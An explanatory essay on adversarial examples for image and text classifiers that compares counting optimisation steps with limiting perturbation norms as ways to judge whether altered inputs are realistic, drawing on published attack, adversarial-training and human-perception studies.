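# Using optimisation step counts to judge the realism of adversarial examples

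## How adversarial examples are made and what counts as realistic

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. In the classic case, an image classifier gives an absurd label to a photograph that looks ordinary to a person. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the changes, and AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a series of them as ostriches.

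Most adversarial examples are made by optimisation. A program works out which small change would increase the model's error, makes that change, and repeats. The number of steps is easy to record and could be used to judge realism, on the assumption that an input that takes a long search to find is unlikely to occur naturally. Researchers usually limit the size of the change instead, assuming that a small change leaves the content of the picture intact. No known study directly compares step counts with judgements of realism, so the evidence has to come from work that counted steps for other purposes.

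### The classifier, its loss and its boundary

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. For example, if a classifier with three labels gives a photograph 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for guacamole, its answer is cat.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is about the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. Here the probability of cat is 0.70, so the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If a change to the picture lowers the probability of cat to 0.30, the loss rises to about 1.20, and at least one of the other two labels must now have a higher probability than cat.

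We can treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where the model's two leading labels tie, and crossing it changes the model's answer. An attack on the cat photograph starts on the cat side of the boundary and must end on the other side.

The perturbation is the altered image minus the original. A norm measures its length, which is how far the image has moved. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three norms in common use. An image of three grey pixels might have the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If it is altered to (0.53, 0.20, 0.86), the perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04).

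- L0 is the number of pixels that changed, which is 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L-infinity, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.04.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. Brightening only the first pixel by 0.05 gives the same L2 length as before, but a smaller L0 (1) and a larger L∞ (0.05). A norm limit, written ε, caps whichever norm the researcher has picked. Under an L∞ limit of 0.04, the attacker may change every pixel in the image by up to 0.04.

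### One step, many steps

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each pixel value: how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

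Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change the label assigned by GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period.

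Their explanation of why such small changes have such a large effect is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one of the model's scores is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If each pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score grows by ε·m·n. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score grows by 10.5, a large increase even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because about half the pixel values move the wrong way. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this difference on handwritten digits. The classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but tailored changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

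Real networks are only roughly linear, though, and a direction that raises the loss at the start may stop doing so further along. The single-step attack therefore underestimates how badly a model can fail, a point that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats in its account of the method's history. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

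xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The image after t iterations is xₜ, and the step size α is how far one iteration moves each pixel value. Π stands for projection, which brings the image back within the norm limit if a step has taken it outside. Under an L∞ limit, projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. A single iteration from the original image with α equal to ε is the same as the one-step attack.

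The attacker also chooses how many iterations to run. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by 1 per iteration on a scale of 0 to 255. They set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the limit on each pixel's total change, so a limit of 16 gave 20 iterations. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the limit without too much computation. This setting differs from the step count, which is the number of iterations a stated attack needs before the model first gives the wrong output.

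An attack may run for many more steps than it needs to change the model's answer. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, an undated tutorial, Athalye altered a photograph of a cat so that a model would label it "guacamole". This was a targeted attack (an untargeted one accepts any wrong label), so each step aimed to reduce a loss that measured how far the model was from answering guacamole. The attack ran for 100 iterations with an L∞ limit of 2/255. At iteration 10 the loss was 4.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5% for guacamole. At iteration 20 it was 0.58, or 56%. The probability reached 97% by iteration 30 and 99% by iteration 100. The answer had therefore changed by about iteration 20, and using the full 100 as the step count would overstate the number needed at least fivefold. Athalye also stepped along the gradient itself rather than its sign,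 so the distance covered in each step varied with the steepness of the loss, and his steps are not the same unit as those in the formula above.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the perturbation limit for each of several images. The loss levelled off after a small number of iterations and reached a similar final value every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

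### Fixing the size or fixing the error

PGD takes the permitted size of the change as given and makes the model as wrong as it can within it. A minimum-norm attack takes the wrong answer as given and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model giving a wrong label to x + δ

where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ its length. The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues was of this kind, with a chosen target label. They could not solve the problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss for the target label, and searched over the weight. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, presented a quicker method that keeps a norm limit but adjusts ε as it runs, so as to bring the image close to the decision boundary. Either way, the length that comes out is only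 an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes explicit. The attack has found one perturbation of that length that works, and a better search might find a shorter one.

Attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size tend to finish at that limit, according to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The size of a PGD perturbation therefore mostly reflects the ε the researcher chose. Minimum-norm attacks usually finish closer to the original image, and the size of their perturbations depends much more on the image and the model. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, describes their problem as harder because they must find a perturbation that works and also shrink it. Extra iterations used for shrinking make the altered image more like the original.

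### Three meanings of "realistic"

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that, twelve years after the first adversarial examples, the field still had no systematic framework for the realism of attacks. Part of the difficulty is that "realism" covers at least three properties, and an input can have one without another.

An input may be realistic because it looks unaltered or natural to a person. These tests differ slightly, since only the first needs an original for comparison. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them as "indistinguishable perturbation" and "non-suspicious input". Athalye's guacamole cat passes both tests because it looks identical to the original photograph of a cat.

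The cat image is unrealistic in the second sense because it has no real chance of occurring in ordinary use. No camera would produce that exact pattern of tiny shifts by accident. Szegedy and colleagues described such images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits, and Goodfellow and colleagues called them unlikely to occur naturally.

Gilmer and colleagues give an example of the reverse case, a stop sign that has blown over in the wind. A self-driving car will eventually meet one without any attacker, but the change is obvious because the sign is lying on the ground. Ordinary photographs can also defeat a model. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a test set of them, ImageNet-A, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how it was built. The compilers gathered pictures that users had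 uploaded, discarded those that a standard classifier got right or got wrong with low confidence, and did some manual filtering, which left 7,500. No pixels were changed, so the perturbation and step count are both zero, and these photographs strictly fall outside the definition of an adversarial example given above. They are real but not typical, because the compilers selected heavily for failure.

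In the third meaning, used in security, an adversarial example is realistic if a real attacker could produce it. This depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regarded a threat model as an integral part of any defence, since without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Such people crop the video or film it again off a television screen. The result is realistic in the third sense but clearly fails the first, because every viewer can see that the picture has changed, though viewers don't mind as long as they can watch the fight. When Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real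 product whose attackers would *need* a change that nobody could detect, they found no compelling example, at least as of 2018.

The cat does worse here than one might expect, because making it requires the model's gradients and control over exact pixel values, and someone facing a camera has no such control over pixels. The attack also stopped working when Athalye rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees. But Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. Athalye then made a more robust version of the cat by averaging the loss over ten randomly rotated copies at every iteration, and it still fooled the classifier when rotated. This version needed a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 2/255 for the first, so it looks less realistic when judged by perturbation size, even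 though an attacker would prefer it.

Whether an attacker can use an adversarial example also depends on several properties, and images made under the same size limit can differ widely on them. Panebianco and colleagues used four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 0.1, to make a remote classifier that returned only its confidence scores label photographs of cats as "dog". They then tested whether the images survived JPEG compression, escaped an automatic detector and went unnoticed by the 127 people who answered a survey. About 15% of the images from one method, Square Attack, kept nearly all their effect after compression, but the detector separated them from clean images almost perfectly. SimBA-DCT did well with human viewers, but only 1.3% of its images survived compression. With the researchers' own method, ECLIPSE, 19% of images survived compression, and the detector did no better than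 chance.

Step count and perturbation size are only proxies for how an input looks, how often it will turn up, and who could make it. Perturbation size compares two lists of pixel values, so it can be a poor guide to how visible a change is. Hardly anyone would notice a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, yet Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that for most images this change is large under any of the norms. Step count depends on the model, the attack and the step size α. Halving α means that the same route to the same image takes about twice as many steps.

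## The case for counting optimisation steps

A step count describes one run of an attack. Suppose the attack starts from an image x₀ whose correct label is y, and xₜ is the image after t iterations. The step count, written κ, is

κ = the smallest t for which the model's answer to xₜ is not y

For a targeted attack, κ is the smallest t for which the model's answer is the target. For an untargeted attack, κ is 0 if the model was already wrong before the attack. If an attack never succeeds, κ is undefined. A researcher could then call an adversarial example realistic if its κ is below some threshold, say 10.

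### What has to stay fixed

A step-count threshold only makes sense if every run uses the same model, attack, norm limit, loss, step size, starting point and stopping rule. Changing any one of these can change the count for the same photograph.

Some attacks need more iterations than others. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) combined several kinds of alteration in one attack, and the combined versions were weaker after 100 iterations than after 300, perhaps because they have more parameters to optimise. The step count also depends on the loss. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) used a new loss in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with other losses, depending on the dataset and model. Some images therefore have a step count only under certain losses, because the attack fails under the others.

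Many attacks start from a random point within the norm limit, so the same photograph can get a different count each time. Restarts also make the count ambiguous. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) includes an evaluation that runs PGD from five random starts, with 40 steps from each. If the first four starts fail and the fifth succeeds at its 12th step, the count is 12 for the successful run but 172 for the whole search.

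The stopping rule needs care because papers usually report the full length of a run, like the 100 iterations for the guacamole cat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how long the attack took to converge. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), the recommendation has long been at least 1,000 iterations. At that setting, one evaluation on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training. The same paper cut the number of PGD computations by up to 96% by stopping early, so a figure like 1,000 is mostly a safety margin and a poor guide to κ.

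### A few small steps cannot go far

PGD with a fixed step size moves each pixel value by at most α per iteration. Projection can only bring a pixel closer to its original value. If dₜ is the largest change to any pixel after t steps, then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + α

When the attack starts from the original image, d₀ = 0. The change is therefore at most α after one step and 2α after two, and after k steps

dₖ ≤ kα

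With a step size α of 2/255, an image that fools the model after three steps has no pixel more than 6/255 from its original value, about 2.4% of the range from black to white. We therefore know from a low step count that the change is small, without measuring it. After many steps, the change could be large or small, because a pixel can move up and then back down to where it began.

The norm limit still applies, so the full bound is the smaller of kα and ε, and the step count tightens it only when kα is below ε. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* used an α of 2/255, an ε of 8/255 and up to 10 steps, which are common choices for small images. With these settings, kα reaches ε at the fourth step, so every count from 4 to 10 gives the same bound. A random start weakens the bound further, because a pixel may already be ε away from its original value before the first step.

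Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, avoided the overlap by setting the step size α to ε/k, where k is the total number of steps. After i steps no pixel has moved more than iε/k. This bound grows with every step and reaches ε only at the last one, so the attack doesn't need a separate norm limit.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, derived the same kind of bound for text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient attack can change those numbers much as it changes pixel values. Li and colleagues limited each step to a straight-line length of α, so t steps move the embeddings by at most tα. They pointed out that, with α fixed, the number of steps determines how large a region the attack can search. When they trained models on examples made this way, a norm limit of ε = 1 gave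 exactly the same accuracy figures as no limit, because the steps never moved the embeddings that far.

Similar settings are still in use. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) ran one of its comparison methods with three steps, a step size α between 0.025 and 0.15, and a limit ε between 0.15 and 0.6, depending on the dataset. Three steps therefore cover a total of 0.075 to 0.45. If the smallest α was paired with the smallest ε and the largest α with the largest ε, an attack starting from the unaltered text would not reach the limit in either case, and the step count alone would bound the change.

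### A long search finds rare inputs

An adversarial attack changes an input to make a model fail, and each optimisation step builds on the changes that helped. Cameras, weather and careless typing also alter inputs, but they don't select for changes that cause mistakes. The more steps an input needed, the less likely it seems that an unguided process would have produced it.

When an attack draws ordinary variations of a photograph at random, the number of tries it needs is a direct but noisy estimate of how rare the failure is in ordinary use. If a fraction p of the variations fool the model, the attack needs 1/p tries on average. So if it typically succeeds after about 1,000 tries, about one variation in 1,000 fools the model, and a camera that produces the same variations will fool it about as often.

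The link is weaker for gradient attacks, since they do not sample. The one-step attack on GoogLeNet takes one step whenever it succeeds, yet Goodfellow and colleagues thought such inputs unlikely to occur naturally. A low count therefore doesn't show that mistakes near an image are common. At best, a high count from a strong attack suggests that they are hard to find and that an unguided process will rarely find them.

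### No distance measure to agree on

A norm limit requires choosing a norm, and text has no obvious one. Changing "good" to "decent" or "bad" replaces one word either way, but only "bad" reverses the meaning of a review.

Li and colleagues ran into this when they set up a common test for attacks that swap words for synonyms. To keep the altered texts of good quality they imposed four limits:

- a similarity score of at least 0.84 between the original and altered text, computed by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors
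- at most 50 candidate synonyms for each word
- changes to at most 30% of the words in news items, or 10% in film reviews, which are longer
- a cap on queries, meaning the number of times the attack may consult the model, equal to 50 times the number of words in the text.

They set the limit at 50 synonyms because extra candidates beyond about 50 hardly lowered the model's accuracy in the attacks. That is a sensible way to set up a benchmark, but it doesn't establish that the 50th candidate is a good synonym. Counting steps avoids these choices, and the same rule can be applied to images, text and sound.

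In practice, most step counts depend on a distance measure. The step size α is a distance, and someone has to choose whether it measures the largest change to one pixel value or the straight-line length of the whole move. On an image with 150,000 pixel values, a step that changes each value by α has a straight-line length of about 387α. In a simple word-swapping attack that replaces each word at most once, the number of replacements equals the number of changed words, which is the L0 norm.

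The number of queries an attack makes is the closest measure to a count that doesn't involve distance, and Li and colleagues reported it for every defence they tested. They read a high number as a sign that the *model* was hard to attack, but the number could be misleading even for that purpose. On news items, the TextFooler attack averaged 583 queries against RanMASK, a defence that averages the model's scores over many randomly altered copies of the text, and 419 against the researchers' own defence, FreeLB++. Yet RanMASK was easier to beat, with the attack succeeding 59% of the time against it and 46% against FreeLB++.

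### What researchers have used the count for

Nobody appears to have proposed the step count as a measure of realism, in papers or on forums such as LessWrong. Some researchers detect whether an input has already been altered by attacking it and counting the steps the attack takes. Most of the other precedents come from adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples against a model as it learns and train it to answer them correctly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a LessWrong post, describes the goal as correctly classifying every image within ε of a natural one. Meeting that goal generally takes a larger model, because the decision boundary has to be more complicated.

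Cai and colleagues used the number of steps, k, as a measure of attack strength. They thought that training against a strong attack from the start made models overfit to that attack, so they began with no attack and added one step whenever the model's accuracy against all the attacks so far had stopped improving for 10 passes through the training data. They set α to ε/k, so a 20-step attack could move a pixel no further than a 5-step attack, and the extra steps only made the search finer. They also chose k in advance, so it was not a step count in the sense of κ.

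Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) came closer to κ with friendly adversarial training, which they introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Ordinary PGD continues after the model is wrong, and can push a picture of one class deep into the region of another, which makes training very difficult. Their version stops as soon as the model is wrong, or a fixed number of steps (τ) later. As τ grew, accuracy on unaltered images fell, while accuracy on adversarial images levelled off once τ was above about 2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a large network trained this way classified 89.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% after standard adversarial training. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was about the same for both methods (46.1% for friendly training and 45.8% for standard).

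In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, standard adversarial training essentially failed once the norm limit ε exceeded 0.06. Training that stopped the attack at the first wrong answer, or one step later, kept working at higher limits, up to the 0.15 they tested. When the attack stopped three steps after the first wrong answer (τ = 3), performance dropped once ε passed 0.09. Stopping early evidently kept the examples usable for training when the norm limit was too loose to do so. However, Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the images looked realistic.

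They also recorded the average number of steps during training. It rose gradually, then jumped slightly both times they reduced the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes in each update. They took this to mean that the model was becoming more robust, which seems right, but it makes the step count an awkward criterion of realism. The original photographs had not changed, yet a threshold of, say, five steps would have accepted some altered versions early in training and rejected new versions of the same photographs later.

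The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* discusses this method alongside that of Cai and colleagues, and describes both as adjusting attack strength in a practical way, without a quantitative criterion.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gave κ the most definite job. It used the least number of PGD steps needed to fool the model as a proxy for a photograph's distance from the decision boundary, which it put more precisely at κα (how well this works as a distance is disputed). Photographs near the boundary are easy to attack, and the method gives them more weight in training:

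w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

K is the maximum number of steps, and λ is a setting that shifts the curve. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight w lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0 and K at 10, a photograph that takes two steps to attack has a weight of about 0.998, one that takes five has 0.5, and one that takes eight has 0.002. The method then divides each weight by the total for its batch. If λ is extremely large, every photograph counts equally and the result is standard adversarial training.

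The algorithm computes κ slightly differently from its definition. It always runs all K steps and adds 1 for each step that begins with the model correct. If an image fools the model but a later step makes the model correct again, the count starts rising again. The algorithm doesn't check the image after the final step, so a κ of 10 out of 10 can mean either that the attack succeeded on that step or that it never succeeded.

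On CIFAR-10, the weighting raised a large network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.0% to 57.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 86.9% to 85.8%. These figures come from the best version of each model saved during training. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't defend equally well against all other attacks. The weights were kept equal for the first 30 rounds of training because the distance estimate is less informative before the classifier has learned properly.

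The weight applies to the original photograph, and a high κ means that this photograph lies well inside its class, as a clear picture of a cat might. Someone who used κ to judge realism would assign the same high number to the altered picture at the end of the run and treat it as a sign that the picture is less realistic. The two uses are compatible, but success at the first is not evidence that the second works.

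The work that comes closest to linking step counts with realism is on text. Li and colleagues removed the norm limit from an existing training method, FreeLB, ran more steps, and named the result FreeLB++. On news items, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.6% to 51.5%. As the number of steps increased, accuracy peaked at 5 steps on unaltered text and at 30 under attack. As a possible explanation, they suggested that beyond the best number of steps the altered examples "may become dissimilar to the original", but they did not measure this similarity.

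*SemRoDe* (2024) described how, after enough optimisation steps, a word's embedding moves closer to that of a neighbouring word. The text then effectively contains a different word, which may not be a synonym. Results got worse when training used so many steps that this happened often.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, credited Li and colleagues with dropping the norm limit and adding steps, and warned that too many steps hurt accuracy. Their evidence for this is mixed. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, FreeLB++ was right on 93.4% of unaltered sentences when trained with 30 steps and 92.0% with 50, a difference of about 12 of the 872 test sentences. On a test set of 25,000 full-length film reviews, its accuracy was 92.3% at both settings. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues used their own training method,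 accuracy on unaltered text also fell with more steps.

They attributed the drop in accuracy to examples that had gone too far past the decision boundary, and a separate experiment supports this explanation. They trained a model only on sentences whose words had been swapped until the sentences fooled an earlier model. The new model learned those sentences almost perfectly but was right on only about 15% of ordinary ones, far worse than guessing between positive and negative. They then undid the last swap in each sentence, which returned the sentence to the correct side of the boundary, and trained again. Accuracy on ordinary sentences returned to about 93%. Undoing one swap is unlikely to have made the sentences much more realistic, so a drop in accuracy after a long search is weak evidence that the search has produced unrealistic text.

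## The case for limiting the size of the change

The usual alternative to counting steps is to measure the size of the change in the finished input. An altered image passes if its perturbation is within the norm limit ε, however the attacker found it. There are good practical reasons to prefer this criterion, but studies with human participants give much weaker support for the assumption that images that pass also look unaltered.

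### What the limit offers

Anyone who has the original and adversarial images can check whether the change is within the limit by subtracting one from the other. The result doesn't depend on whether the attacker used PGD, a single large step or a photo editor. This check doesn't require the model or the attack's settings, which are both needed to verify a step count. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) say that norm limits make comparisons across attacks and models reproducible.

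A norm limit also describes a fixed set of images, so a researcher can try to prove that a model gives the same answer on all of them. One kind of proof uses a bound on how fast the model's scores can change. Suppose no label's score changes by more than K per unit of distance, and the leading label is ahead of the next by a gap g. A perturbation of length ε can lower the leading score by at most Kε and raise the runner-up by at most Kε, so the answer cannot change as long as

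2Kε < g

If K is 10 and g is 3, no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change the answer, even one found by an attack that nobody has invented yet. A finding that a model withstands 10 steps applies only to the attack that took those steps.

Without a proof, a robustness score still depends on the attack used to measure it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the worst image within the limit is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore run an attack and report what it finds, and a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. By 2018, stronger attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their papers claimed.

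The limit also saves a lot of labelling. If a person has labelled a photograph as a cat and ε is small enough, every image within ε of it still shows a cat. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as label propagation. It lets researchers test a model on any number of new images without having anyone label them. This must be right for some small ε, but the argument doesn't establish how small ε has to be.

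The choice of norm also matters, because the same limit can allow very different changes. A limit on the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, can allow a few glaring dots or a faint change spread over many pixels, and both can fool the model. Shirian and colleagues allowed a total change of 20 on ordinary photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In an image with 150,000 values, an attacker could reach this total by changing 20 values from 0 to 1, or by changing every value by about 0.00013. The researchers then capped the change to any single value and reran three L1 attacks. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%.

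### Whether people see what the norm measures

Most researchers adopted pixel norms without checking them against human vision. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with over 100 citations, that used such norms in attacks. In about a fifth of the 27, the researchers assumed the norm matched human perception but gave no evidence. In half, they used it because other papers did, and in the rest they gave no justification.

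Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the assumption on 399 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant chose the best of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a model, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so a drop in accuracy meant that the alteration had changed what the image appeared to show.

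The L0 experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. An automatic attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. One of the researchers then edited the same digits by hand, with feedback from the model, and changed 4.5%, or about 35 of the 784 pixels. For L2 and L∞, the researchers ran gradient attacks on photographs from CIFAR-10. They kept the norm the same while steering one set of altered photographs towards a high structural similarity (SSIM) score and the other towards a low one. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images.

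| Norm and size of change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct when altered to fool the model | Correct when altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits, where people who saw the hand-edited versions were almost always wrong and rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5. The results for photographs need more caution because the limits were loose. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the common limit of 8/255 for such photographs. An L2 length of 6 corresponds to a typical change of about 11% of the full range in every pixel value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, although such limits might also prevent ordinary attacks from working.

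People can often recognise a cat in a picture that has obviously been tampered with, so this study couldn't measure whether they noticed the change. Sen and colleagues tested that directly by having participants press an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one notch at a time and stop when they first saw a difference from the original. The test used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten perturbation patterns for each, including patterns from the one-step attack and PGD. The analysis included only the 42 of 68 enrolled participants who passed all four attention checks.

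The design made it possible to test all the norms at once. The general Lp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2. Eight of the ten patterns changed s pixel values by the same amount a and left the others alone. For these patterns the norm is

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

If two patterns change the same number of values, and each pattern changes all of its values by a single amount a, their Lp norms are equal only when a is the same for both, whatever p is. If people notice one pattern at a smaller a than the other, no choice of p makes the norm match what they see.

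How large a change had to be before people noticed it depended on its location and colour. On the cat, changes to 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median size of 62, on a scale from 0 to 255. When the 288 values were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37. On the panda, people noticed changes to all three colour values of 96 pixels at 31, but changes to only the red values of 288 pixels at 57.5. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

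The norms in common use also matched poorly with what people noticed. In the macaw image, participants noticed the PGD pattern at a median L2 length of 1,049, but an overall loss of contrast only at 4,402. Across the image's 268,203 values, these lengths correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 brightness levels out of 255. An L2 limit set where participants noticed the contrast loss would therefore allow PGD patterns about four times as strong as those they could already see. The L3 norm fitted the judgements best of all the measures in the study, but its value at the point of noticing still varied a lot.

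Three photographs are enough to refute the claim that some norm matches human vision for every image and every kind of change, but they are a weak basis for estimating how large the mismatch usually is. Most of the patterns were designed for the test, and an ordinary attack would not change only a cat's eyes. Participants could also look back at the original as often as they liked, which few real viewers can do. A norm might still rank a single attack's outputs fairly well by how visible the changes are.

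### Small changes with large norms

A norm limit can exclude an image that looks unaltered, such as the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier. Take a row of four pixels that crosses a sharp edge, with values (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9). If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The third pixel changes by 0.8, about 25 times a limit of 8/255, and the same kind of change occurs along every sharp edge in the picture.

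Sharif and colleagues measured two published adversarial examples, small photographs of a dog and a horse that had been slightly shifted and rotated. A classifier labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck, although both images still looked like the originals. Each image had an L2 distance from its original of at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and an L∞ distance of at least 0.87, out of a possible 1. Other kinds of change can also produce natural-looking images that are far from the original by these measures.

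Raising ε, the limit on the size of the change, would admit images that people can hardly recognise. Borji (2026) made such images on purpose in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. His attack resembles PGD in reverse. Each step lowers the loss, so the model keeps giving the correct label, and the projection pushes the image outwards whenever it comes closer to the original than a chosen distance. The photographs become coloured noise, but the model still assigns the original label with almost full confidence.

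Borji tested these images on people in a pilot study with CIFAR-10 photographs. Participants recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, 63% of those at an L2 distance of 5, 9% at a distance of 12, and 8% at a distance of 16, where the model still classified every image correctly. With only five participants and 12 to 23 judgements at each distance, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

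An L2 limit ε must be at least 15.83 to accept the shifted dog and horse, so it would also accept the images at a distance of 12, which hardly anyone could recognise. A step count doesn't help with Borji's images either, because κ is undefined when the model never gives a wrong answer.

These images also show that robustness inside a norm limit implies little about images outside it. Borji tested a model that adversarial training had made fairly robust, with 45% accuracy under PGD. His attack succeeded every time against both this model and the undefended one.

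### A different class inside the limit

A more serious problem for the labelling argument is that a change within the limit can alter an image's true class. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched for such images among the MNIST digits.

The method alters digits without using the model under attack. Given an 8, a program searches the training digits of other classes, trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size, for the digit closest to the 8. Suppose this is a 3. Under the L0 norm, the program groups the pixels that differ between the two digits into clusters and changes only the clusters that matter for turning the 8 into a 3. It changed about 26 pixels on average. Under the L∞ norm, it moves every pixel towards the 3 by up to 0.3.

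Forty people then labelled altered versions of 100 digits. Their most common answer differed from the original label for 55% of the L0 versions and 21% of the L∞ versions. When Jacobsen and colleagues required at least 70% of the viewers to agree on the new label, the figures fell to 48% and 14%. The viewers labelled unaltered digits almost perfectly, so poor handwriting can't explain these results.

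The models mostly kept the old label. On the L∞ digits that had changed class for people, a model trained with PGD to withstand L∞ attacks never agreed with the human label. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that training for robustness makes such mistakes more likely, but their figures support this only weakly. An ordinary model also scored 0% on these L∞ digits. On the L0 digits, the ordinary model agreed with people 54% of the time and a model built to withstand L0 changes agreed 38% of the time, a difference of roughly nine digits out of about 55. Another robust model agreed 58% of the time.

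Regardless of these figures, if a model correctly labels an 8 and gives the same answer to every image within ε of it, the model must be wrong about any of those images that is now a 3. A proof that the model is robust at that ε would also prove that it makes this mistake.

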